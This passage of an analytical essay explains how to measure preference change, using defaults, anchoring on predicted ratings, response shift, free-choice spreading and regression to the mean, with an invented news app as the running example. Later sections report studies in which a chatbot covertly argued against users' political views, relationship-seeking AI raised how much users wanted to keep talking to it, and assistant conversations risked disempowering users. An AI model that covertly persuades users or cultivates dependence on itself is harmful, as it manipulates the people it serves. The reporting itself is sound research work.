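| Food | 969 | 29.4% and 22.7% | 25.5% and 23.5% |

In the repeated questionnaire experiment, the whole effect lasted until the second day. The first experiment showed a similar pattern, but its second-day difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the effect on food choices disappeared, and chance could explain the rest.

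In other settings, the effect of a default can vanish as soon as the default is gone. In *From self-interest to collective action*, participants decided how much to take from a shared resource, and some saw a selfish or a generous default. Once the experimenters removed the defaults, the groups took similar amounts, averaging 16.9 after the selfish default and 16.3 after the generous one in the last five rounds.

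### What can persist besides a preference

An effect can outlast the frame even if preferences have not changed. Participants in the questionnaire experiments, for example, might have remembered their first answer and repeated it to be consistent.

Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues also tested whether attitudes had changed. In the repeated experiment, people who chose the longer questionnaire rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, while those who chose the normal one rated the longer version 3.86. A statistical analysis suggested that the first choice had improved people's attitudes, which then affected the second choice. But the same pattern could appear if people who already liked long questionnaires chose them on both days. The experimenters had randomised the default, not the choice, and average attitudes did not differ detectably between people who had seen the default and those who had not.

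That null result does not rule out a change in attitude either. The default led only about an extra 9% of people to choose the longer questionnaire. Even if choosing it had caused the entire 1.2-point gap in attitude, the default would have raised the group's average attitude by only about 0.1 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

People can also learn a way of choosing from how options are presented. In de Haan and Linde's experiment in *'Good Nudge Lullaby'*, participants repeatedly chose from six options that were hard to compare. According to *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a news report from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), one group always had the best option as its default for 25 rounds, while the other had random defaults. Both groups then got random defaults. The group that had learned to trust the defaults kept following them more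 often and made worse choices. An analyst who treated those choices as preferences would conclude that these people had come to want worse options.

Readers of a news app may learn to tap whatever comes first. Randomising the order prevents this habit from favouring politics over sport, but readers may still tap the word "politics" out of habit. Testing them on an unfamiliar screen, without the usual labels and colours, would weaken the cues that prompt these habits.

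Beliefs can also outlast the layout that produced them. Readers who saw politics first for months may still believe, after the layout changes, that editors consider it more important. The equal-information test from the previous section can check for this. An effect can also persist through the options people have, as it did through followed accounts on X, but the probe menus rule out that explanation here.

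Measuring again after a longer gap helps separate a brief memory from a more durable effect. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a two-week default encouraged people to work standing up, and a weaker effect remained two months later. But we cannot infer the cause of an effect from its duration, because a habit can last for two months and a real change in preference can fade within a week. Ratings on a scale with fixed reference points can provide evidence that does not come from choices.

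### A neutral layout for the news app

Suppose the invented app now shows its user the same probe menus, with the same added information, in a neutral layout. The two stories appear side by side in random order, with pictures of equal size. The user picks politics 55% of the time, compared with 57% in the ordinary layout. In January, the figure was 50% in both layouts.

The log-odds fall from about 0.3 to 0.2, so the ordinary layout accounts for about 0.1 of the year's rise of 1.0, and 0.2 remains. Detecting such a small drop would take almost 10,000 choices in each layout, so a company would have to pool data from many users to estimate it.

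Goldin and Reck note that if people sometimes follow a frame, randomising it evenly pulls the average towards 50%. A user who always tapped the left-hand story would pick politics half the time, whatever they preferred. The analyst should therefore also look at the two positions separately. Suppose the user picks politics 60% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If each choice counts as a separate decision, Goldin and Reck's formula gives 50 ÷ (50 + 40), or 56%, among the choices that do not depend on position. The average across both positions is 55%, and both figures are about 0.2 in log-odds, so randomising the position has hidden very little of the user's leaning towards politics. The remaining 0.2 could be a change in preference, a habit of choosing politics, or a taste that the user already had and discovered by reading.

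## Asking people what they want

People can get into the habit of picking politics stories without enjoying them more. Asking the invented user to rate stories after reading them would therefore add evidence that clicks cannot supply about the remaining 0.2. But people often work out a rating on the spot, and what the app shows them can affect their answer.

### Ratings that follow the prediction on the screen

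Many recommenders display a predicted rating beside an item and later ask the user to rate it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments that tested whether the displayed rating pulls the user's own rating towards it, an effect called anchoring. The same team's earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the detailed results.

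In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom that was new to them and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw a prediction of their rating, which the experimenters had made up. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating if it was 1.5 stars | Average rating if it was 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
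| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The gap of 0.70 stars in the top row equals 0.71 standard deviations. The gap was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably affected how they chose a rating more than how they experienced the programme. When the experimenters described the system as unfinished, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and could have been due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that trust in the system matters. But with only about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain the difference between the two gaps.

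The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Each watched an unfamiliar show, and some saw a prediction that the experimenters had raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. People rated the show 0.40 stars above the recommender's true prediction after seeing a raised one, and 0.12 stars below it after seeing a lowered one. These two groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that were off by up to 1.5 stars. Each star of error in the prediction moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars.

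If the invented app predicted ratings for politics stories that were one star too high in December, its user might rate those stories about a third of a star higher without enjoying them any more. The ratings would also be closer to the predictions, making the app look more accurate than it is.

Hiding the predictions when asking for ratings is safer than correcting the ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that such corrections worked poorly, probably because anchoring varies so much between people and items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the error in the prediction and a person's rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so an analyst cannot just subtract a third of a star from everyone's ratings.

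These experiments measured ratings that people gave within minutes of seeing a prediction. They do not show whether months of inflated predictions would change what people like, and the workshop paper leaves that question open.

### When the scale changes

Even without a displayed prediction, the same answer can mean different things at different times. Health researchers call this response shift and have studied it mainly in patients who rate their own quality of life. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the usual three-part definition from Sprangers and Schwartz (1999). A person may use the scale differently (recalibration), change how much weight they give to each component of what they are rating (reprioritisation), or redefine what they are rating (reconceptualisation).

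Suppose the invented user rates political news at 75 out of 100 in January and 60 in December. Each of these changes would be enough to lower the rating, although the user likes every story as much as before:

| What changed | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The user's liking is 6, and the best coverage they can imagine is worth 8, so the rating is 6 ÷ 8, or 75% | Liking is still 6, but after an outstanding series of reports the best imaginable is worth 10, so the rating is 60% |
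| Reprioritisation | The news scores 80 for information and 55 for entertainment, and information counts for 80% of the rating, which gives 75 | The scores are the same, but information now counts for only 20%, which gives 60 |
| Reconceptualisation | "Political news" means election reports, which the user rates at 75 | It now also means party quarrels, which the user has always rated at 45, and the average is 60 |

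Some questionnaires collect the components separately. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes* describes one in which patients name the five most important areas of their lives, rate each area, and divide 100 points among them by importance. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight, and a researcher can see whether the areas, ratings or weights have changed.

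Distinguishing reprioritisation from recalibration is useful for measuring preference change. The weight a person gives to each quality of a story is part of their preference, so reprioritisation is a real change in what the user wants, although a single rating would misrepresent it as a loss of interest in politics. Recalibration is purely a measurement error.

A control group does not remove that error. Howard and colleagues, who raised the problem in educational research in the 1970s, pointed out that comparing self-ratings requires the treated and untreated groups to judge themselves by the same standard. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* describes their argument. If only the app's users have read the outstanding reports, only they become stricter, and comparing the two groups produces a false difference of 15 points, which is a differential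 error. Asking about sport as well would help if the users had become stricter about all news, but not if only about politics.

Ratings alone cannot show how strict someone has become. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* discusses patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no improvement in their quality of life. Their standards may have risen as they recovered. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that there is no external standard of known accuracy for checking a self-report.

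### Three ways to correct for it

One remedy is to ask people to rate their earlier state again. In December, the hypothetical user would rate how much they like political news now and how much they liked it in January. If both answers are 60, the researcher concludes that the original January rating of 75 came from a more lenient standard and that the user's liking has not changed. This works only if the user applies the same standard to both answers and remembers January accurately.

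In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before radiotherapy and again at the end of it, typically about six weeks later. At the second interview, the patients also re-rated the period before treatment. The researchers expected each patient to reason in much the same way about the two sets of answers given at that interview. But the standard of comparison differed between those two sets in 83 cases, and between the answers given weeks apart in 70. For example, one woman rated her current quality of life at 3 by comparing it with life before cancer, then rated the earlier period at 7 by comparing it with her current state.

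The patients' memories were also unreliable. Only 60 of 162 retrospective answers matched the original ones in both the period the patient had in mind and how they described it. The study was small, but readers would probably find it even harder to recall how they felt about the news a year ago. They might also guess, and someone who believes the app got them interested in politics may give January a low rating to fit that story.

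Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a fictional person whom everyone rates on the same scale. The survey might describe Ana, who reads two politics stories a week and skips the rest, and ask how interested she is in political news. If the user rates Ana at 50 in January and 40 in December, the user has become a stricter rater. The user's rating of their own interest also fell by a fifth, from 75 to 60, so the researcher concludes that the user's interest has not changed.

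This correction assumes that people judge Ana and themselves by the same standard, and that they understand her description the same way both times. A year with a politics-heavy app could undermine both assumptions. Suppose the user now thinks two stories a week is very little but still judges their own interest by the old standard. Ana's rating will fall, and if the user's own interest has also fallen, the researcher would mistake that real fall for a change in the scale.

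Researchers can also use statistics to test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in both groups. This requires several questions about the same interest, such as whether a person looks forward to politics stories and whether they would miss them. The usual model for the answer to question j is:

answer to question j = aⱼ + bⱼ × interest + noise

Here aⱼ is the expected answer when interest is zero, and bⱼ is how much the answer rises with each unit of interest. The researcher checks whether aⱼ and bⱼ are the same for people who use the app and people who do not. If app users answer one question 15 points lower than the model predicts but answer the others as expected, this check can detect the discrepancy.

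The test cannot detect a change in how people answer if it affects every question the way a real change in interest would. Suppose every bⱼ is 1 and the app's users become stricter by 15 points on all the questions. Lowering every aⱼ by 15 predicts the same answers as lowering the users' interest by 15. The questionnaire passes the test, and the researcher reports a loss of interest that did not happen. To rule this out, the researcher needs to know, from something other than the answers, that at least one question has kept its meaning.

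### Liking an AI and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it, because people can enjoy something less and still want more of it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in a randomised trial. They altered the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

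After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, the researchers asked them once a week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Sadness rose in every group during the month, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions, where it averaged 6 points higher. Participants who had used those versions also ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

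Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each person. Liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants, although noise in repeated ratings can make an individual's trend unreliable. They calculated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

Random assignment and repeated questions make this much better evidence of change than a single survey, but they do not rule out response shift. Four weeks with a warm AI may raise a person's standard for what counts as engaging, and random assignment does not prevent this, because the AI itself would be what changed the standard. The groups' helpfulness ratings did not converge in the same way, so participants had not simply begun to use every scale differently.

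The rise in sadness is also hard to interpret. It came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI altogether, so the same question now concerned a bigger loss. But every group faced that loss, so it does not by itself explain why participants with warmer AIs were sadder.

### Approval in the moment

Companies that run chat assistants also collect approval ratings, usually as a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to look for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

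Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the classifier found signs that users had judged or acted against their own values. The method partly guarantees this low approval, because the classifier often recognised such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

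The ratings show that people can approve of a conversation that might harm them, but not that the conversation changed what anyone wanted. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and could not know how the same users would have rated a different response. Someone who took Claude's advice and regretted it a week later might never have returned to say so. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, but the kinds of people giving feedback may also have changed.

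### Instructions, priorities and choices

Developers of AI agents that act for people need to know whether to rely on users' instructions or on their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 US adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One AI agent received a participant's choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices from 13 new pairs.

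The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions was right 71%. Two past choices were as useful as the written instructions. Much of the problem seems to have been that people struggled to put their preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI in the same situation worked about as well as the choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

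Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted later choices, which favours the agent that learned from choices. If a participant repeatedly makes the same mistake, an agent that copies the mistake scores better than one that follows the participant's stated aim. The agent that learned from choices had its largest advantage among people whose decisions most often departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The experiment took about half an hour, so it compares two ways of describing a person's present preferences but doesn't show whether those preferences change.

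In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say matters in an AI's answers with the answers they rate highly. They used existing data from 1,396 people, who had rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity and then scored answers from 21 language models. People who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong in it, but they did not prefer answers that scored higher on Chen and colleagues' text-based measure of that quality.

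Concrete requests were more informative than ratings of the seven general qualities. People who wrote comments asking for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they scored answers, but their ratings did not predict this. When stated priorities and scores disagree, the researcher may therefore have measured the wrong feature of the text, and the person may know what they want.

Participants stated their priorities only once, so these data cannot show whether the priorities changed. Asking again later would not be enough, because people had already rated the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy close to 90 out of 100 on average, which left them little room to report caring more.

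Park's news-app audit has the same gap in its record of what people said they wanted, because the app kept only each user's latest profile. If a reader drifted towards politics and then updated their profile, the profile would match their clicks, and they would appear to have wanted politics all along.

### Why agreement is not enough

It is tempting to treat a report as accurate when it matches what a person does. But if the app influences both the report and the choice, they can agree for that reason. A label such as "95% match", for example, could lead a user both to click on a politics story and to rate it highly. In a simple model:

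report = preference + shared influence + noise in the report

choice = preference + shared influence + noise in the choice

Here "choice" means a score for how strongly a person's choices favour politics. Suppose that preference and the shared influence vary independently between users, each with a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely values are spread.) The two noise terms are also independent, and each has a variance of 0.5. The report and the choice each have a total variance of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. They have preference and the shared influence in common, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 2. The correlation between them is therefore:

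2 ÷ √(2.5 × 2.5) = 0.8

Most researchers would be pleased with that agreement, but preference supplies only 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of the variance in each measure. Removing the shared influence would make the two measures agree less and reflect preference better:

| | With the shared influence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between report and choice | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Share of each measure's variance that comes from preference | 40% | 67% |

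Collecting more ratings and choices would not solve the problem. If the researcher averaged away all the noise, the report and the choice would correlate perfectly, and half the variance in each would still come from the shared influence. The same calculation applies to changes between January and December. Both measures could move towards politics because the app had started to put more flattering labels on politics stories.

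In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could end the study at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Those who said goodbye had reported an average sadness of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who did not. This fits the idea that both measures reflect attachment, but politeness or sentimentality, rather than the app, could also make a person more likely to say goodbye and to report being sad.

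A researcher can look for a shared influence by removing it from one of the measures. Suppose a survey outside the app, with no labels, measures preference plus noise with a variance of 0.5. In the model above, its correlation with choices made inside the app would be 1 ÷ √(1.5 × 2.5), or about 0.52, down from 0.8. This drop would suggest that something in the app affected both original measures, although a noisier survey could produce the same drop. The researcher can test the labels directly by showing them to a random half of users and measuring how much they change ratings and clicks.

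Disagreement between a person's answers is no better as a test, because they can accurately report both liking an AI less and wanting it more.

Researchers could ask the invented user to rate the same politics and sports stories outside the app, and ask people who had never used it to rate them too. If ratings for politics rose relative to sport only among the app's users, habit alone would be a less likely explanation for the remaining 0.2. But the ratings would not show how much of the 0.2 was habit, because points on a rating scale don't convert to log-odds at a fixed rate.

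## Noise that looks like preference change

People who rate the same story twice often give it different ratings, and a choice between two stories can depend on a passing mood or a slip of the thumb. This random variation, called noise, does not always cancel out over many answers. For about 50 years, psychologists ran an experiment in which noise alone could produce the preference change they were looking for.

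### Rating, choosing and rating again

In the free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956, people rate items such as art prints or holiday destinations. They then choose between two items they rated about equally, and later rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this spreading, and took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up, and ease the discomfort by deciding they like it less.

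Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two items are truly worth 6.2 and 5.8 to someone who, because of noise, first rates both of them 6. The person then chooses the better one. If the second ratings are accurate, the chosen item's rating rises by 0.2 and the rejected item's falls by 0.2, which makes a spread of 0.4. The spread appears because the experimenter sorts the items by a choice that already reflected their true values.

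People do not always choose the item they prefer. If this person picks the better one with probability q, then:

expected spread = true difference in worth × (2q − 1)

With q at 80%, the expected spread is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It reaches zero only if the person chooses at random.

Control groups did not solve the problem. Experimenters often compared the choosers with people who rated everything twice without choosing. They left out choosers who had picked the item they first rated lower, typically about a quarter of the choosers, but could not leave out the matching people from the control group because nobody knew what those people would have chosen. The remaining choosers therefore liked the higher-rated item more than the control group did, whether or not choosing had any effect.

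The same mistake can occur when the experimenter measures choices instead of ratings. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds rated three items equally, chose one of them (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and the third item (C). They picked B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters compared this with 50%. But a child who prefers A to B can rank the three items in three ways: ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so a child with fixed preferences would pick B about a third of the time.

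Chen and Risen measured how far the rankings of two options spread apart before people chose between them. Students ranked 15 art prints twice. All of them also chose between the prints they had first placed 7th and 9th, half before the second ranking and half after it.

| Experiment | Spread in ranks, choice before second ranking | Spread in ranks, choice after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, each with a small chance of winning the chosen print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
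| 100 students, promised the chosen print | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The students in the right-hand column ranked the prints a second time before choosing, and their rankings still spread, so only the difference between the columns could be an effect of choosing. In the first experiment, chance could easily explain that difference. In the second, it was larger but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

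### What the dispute settled

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports 10,000 simulations of 10 people rating 80 items. The simulated people's preferences never changed, but their ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart. The spread was large when two items had the same first rating and barely noticeable when the first ratings were far apart. Dissonance theory also predicts this pattern, because a harder choice should cause more discomfort, so finding it does not show that the theory is right.

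The simulations also showed that noisier choices reduce the spread, because they reveal less about what the person prefers. If an experimenter tells one group that their choice is important and that group's ratings spread more, the instruction may have strengthened the effect of choosing on preferences, or it may only have made people choose more carefully.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that noise always produces positive spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong because it assumes that someone's second ratings of two items will, on average, be as far apart as the first. In their counterexample, the first item is truly worth 1, 2 or 3, the second is worth 2, 3 or 4, and noise can move a rating by at most one point. First ratings of 0 and 5 are possible only if the items are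 worth 1 and 4, so the second ratings will differ by 3 on average, rather than the 5 that the proof assumes.

Noise can therefore also produce negative spreading. Suppose that in this model each rating is a point too high 20% of the time and a point too low another 20%, and people choose against their preference 10% of the time. For items first rated two points apart, the expected spread is −0.2.

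Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove a narrower result, which covers the example of 6.2 and 5.8. When two items have the same first rating, noise produces positive spreading on average, provided the errors are independent, people choose what they prefer more often than not, and equal ratings sometimes hide a real difference. They agree that the experiment is flawed but argue that its consistently positive results are evidence of a real effect, because noise alone should sometimes have produced negative ones. This argument has limited force because, as they acknowledge, dissonance researchers mostly used pairs with similar ratings, where noise tends to increase the spread, and negative results may have gone unpublished. The error in the proof also doesn't affect Chen and Risen's own experiments, in which rankings spread before anyone had chosen.

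Experiments in which the choices cannot reveal existing preferences are better evidence of preference change. In one that Izuma and Murayama describe, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen, but the screen showed only nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

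Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing does seem to change people's later ratings, by perhaps two-thirds of what the older studies suggested, but spreading in any one uncorrected study is not evidence of a change.

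The dispute left open what kind of change this is. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked 118 of their 178 participants to rate two snacks while choosing between them. The two ratings had already moved apart before people reported their choice, and they moved part of the way back soon afterwards. In one model that Lee and Holyoak discuss, people begin with only a rough idea of what each snack is worth to them and refine it when they have to compare two similar ones, so they are discovering their tastes more than changing them.

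### Picking what the user seemed to like most

A news app repeats the free-choice experiment if it asks for ratings, sorts topics by what the user clicks next, and then asks for ratings again. Recommenders can also make preferences falsely appear to change without any second choice, because they pick the topics with the highest scores.

Suppose the invented app scores its user's interest in many topics in January. The average score is 50, and politics comes top with 80. If 80% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences in interest and the rest is noise, politics probably came top partly by luck. When interests and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the user's true interest is:

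average + share of variance that is real × (score − average) = 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74

If the user's interests stay the same, politics will therefore score about 74 in December. An analyst could easily conclude that a year of politics stories had made the user tired of politics. A topic that scored 20 in January will rise to about 26, so the user will also seem to have become more interested in a topic that the app rarely showed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can also hide a real change. If the app had increased the user's interest in politics by 6 points, the score would still be about 80 in December, and the analyst would report no change.

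The same thing happens when researchers select people. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes two studies of conversations in which an AI tries to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The first study admitted only people who initially rated their belief in the upper half of the scale. Some of them had probably rated it higher than they usually would, so the group's average would tend to fall even without a conversation. This fall distorts a comparison of each group's ratings before and after, but not a comparison between groups randomly assigned to different versions of the conversation, because it should be the same in each group. The second study included a control group who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. If a control group is selected the same way as the other participants, its fall shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

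An analyst can also use separate data for selection and measurement. The app could use half of January's probe choices to find the user's favourite topic, and the other half as the starting point for measuring change. Errors in the second half did not affect the selection, so the starting estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is rarely possible with the ordinary log, because the recommender learns from every click and its model of the user carries the errors forward.

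The analyst should be equally careful about singling out one reader. If the company noticed the invented user because their clicks had shifted more than almost anyone else's, some of that shift was probably chance, and only new measurements can show how much.

### Why a change is harder to measure than a preference

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance between people that comes from real differences and not from noise. Suppose a company gives every user a score for interest in politics in January and another in December. Each score has a reliability of 0.8, and the two correlate at 0.7. If each score has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the calculation for the change is:

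variance of the change = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6

part that is noise = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

reliability of the change = (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 0.33

Two good measures have produced a poor one. Subtracting January's score from December's removes most of the real differences between users, because people who liked politics in January mostly still like it in December. The noise does not cancel, because each score has its own errors. When two scores have the same variance and reliability:

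reliability of the change = (reliability of each score − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

If the two scores correlated at 0.4, the reliability of the change would be 0.67. Measured changes are therefore least reliable when people's preferences are most stable. Even a very consistent measure has this problem. Students in Chen and Risen's study ranked the same prints twice in one session, and the two rankings correlated at 0.86 on average. If a score had a reliability of 0.86 and correlated at 0.8 with the same score a year later, the reliability of the change would be only 0.3.

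With a reliability of 0.33, noise accounts for two-thirds of the variation in how much users seem to have changed. If a company listed the users whose measured interest in politics had grown most, it would mainly be listing those whose interest was, by chance, underestimated in January and overestimated in December.

A company can still measure the average change precisely. If every user's interest rose by the same amount, the reliability would be zero because there would be no real differences between users' changes, but the average of many users' changes would still be close to the true rise.

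### How much more data can help

After the corrections for options, beliefs and layout, the invented user picked politics 50% of the time in January and 55% in December, a rise of 0.2 in log-odds. For n independent choices, of which a share p are for politics, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately:

1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. With 100 probe choices in each month, it is about 0.2 for both January and December. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two monthly errors, 0.28, which is larger than the change itself. With 10,000 choices in each month, pooled from many users, the standard error of the change falls to 0.028.

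This assumes that each choice is independent evidence, which is not quite true if the same people make many choices. Suppose the true change varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 100 users each make 100 choices in each month, the standard error of their average change, as an estimate for all users, is about 0.057, twice the figure for independent choices. More choices from the same users could not reduce it below 0.05, because those 100 may not be typical. The company would get a more precise estimate by asking more users for fewer choices each.

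Subtracting the change in a comparison group adds that group's random error to the estimate. If the two groups are the same size, the standard error increases by about 40%.

More data does nothing to reduce differential error. Suppose that a year with the app has taught its users to tap the word "politics" out of habit, which adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and that their preference has also risen by 0.1. A comparison group without the habit would not remove it. If the measured change is 0.2 each time, the results look like this:

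| Independent choices in each month | Standard error of the change | 95% confidence interval | Does it include the true preference change of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | −0.36 to 0.76 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.14 to 0.26 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.194 to 0.206 | No |

The small study's estimate is too imprecise to be useful, and the large studies give precise estimates that are wrong. As with response shift, randomly assigning people to use the app does not help. The analyst has to measure preferences differently, for example by using probe menus without the usual topic labels.

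Noise can become a differential error if the app changes how much of it there is. Suppose a user would pick politics 73% of the time when tapping carefully, but using an endless feed has made them careless, which halves β. Their log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and they pick politics 62% of the time. The careless taps are random, but they make the user's preference look half as strong as it is. Averaging more taps would not correct this, because the average would settle at 62%.

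### Measuring a one-point change in opinion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure a small effect outside the laboratory. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

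Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

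An effect of 0.034 is very hard to distinguish from zero. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tests whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, planned for 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so a similar design would need about 13,700 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting 0.034. Asking for people's views at the start reduces this number because the analyst can then account for existing differences. If the first and last answers correlated at 0.8, about 4,900 people in each group would be enough.

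If the three groups in the covert persuasion experiment were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. With the same correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.026. The covert effect of 0.034 would then be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which chance could easily produce, while the open conversation's effect would be almost 14 standard errors from zero. On these assumptions, an experiment of this size can show that the covert effect was much smaller than the open one, but it can't distinguish a covert effect of 0.034 from no effect.

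A larger sample would not remove two other differences between the conditions. People who have just had an openly persuasive conversation may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which would be a differential error. The open conversation's effect may also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation remained a month later. If the 0.36 faded at the same rate, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

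Even a precise estimate would leave open whether people's preferences had changed. Someone might turn against a higher minimum wage, for example, because they now expect it to reduce employment, which is a belief, or because they now care less about low pay, which is a preference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, give a reason to suspect a change in beliefs. In experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems persuaded more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

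Information mainly changes what people expect a policy to do, though it can also draw attention to a goal they had neglected. Researchers could test for this by asking people before and after the eight weeks how many jobs they expect the policy to eliminate and how many lost jobs they would accept for a given rise in pay. If only the first answer changed, the chatbot probably changed a belief rather than a preference.

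## Comparing the measured preference with a baseline nobody observed

After the corrections for options, beliefs and layout, the invented user's leaning towards politics was still 0.2 higher in December than in January. The app's effect is that 0.2 minus the change that would have happened without the app. Nobody observed the user without the app that year, so an analyst has to estimate that change.

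### What goes into an estimated effect

The analyst measures one preference, predicts the other and subtracts, so the result contains the errors in both:

estimated effect = true effect + (bias with the system − bias in the comparison) + shortfall in the predicted baseline + noise

Bias is the average amount by which a method overstates the preference, and the shortfall is the amount by which the predicted baseline is too low. Suppose the app's true effect is 0.05. The method overstates the preference for politics by 0.12 among app users and by 0.04 among other people, so the difference in bias adds 0.08. The analyst predicts that the user would have drifted by 0.05 without the app, but the true figure is 0.15, so the shortfall adds 0.10. Noise lowers the result by 0.03. The estimate is then 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.20, four times the true effect.

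The two biases cancel if they are equal on average. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) gives the same condition for trials in general. If the errors in the two groups have the same average, the estimated effect is less precise but still right on average.

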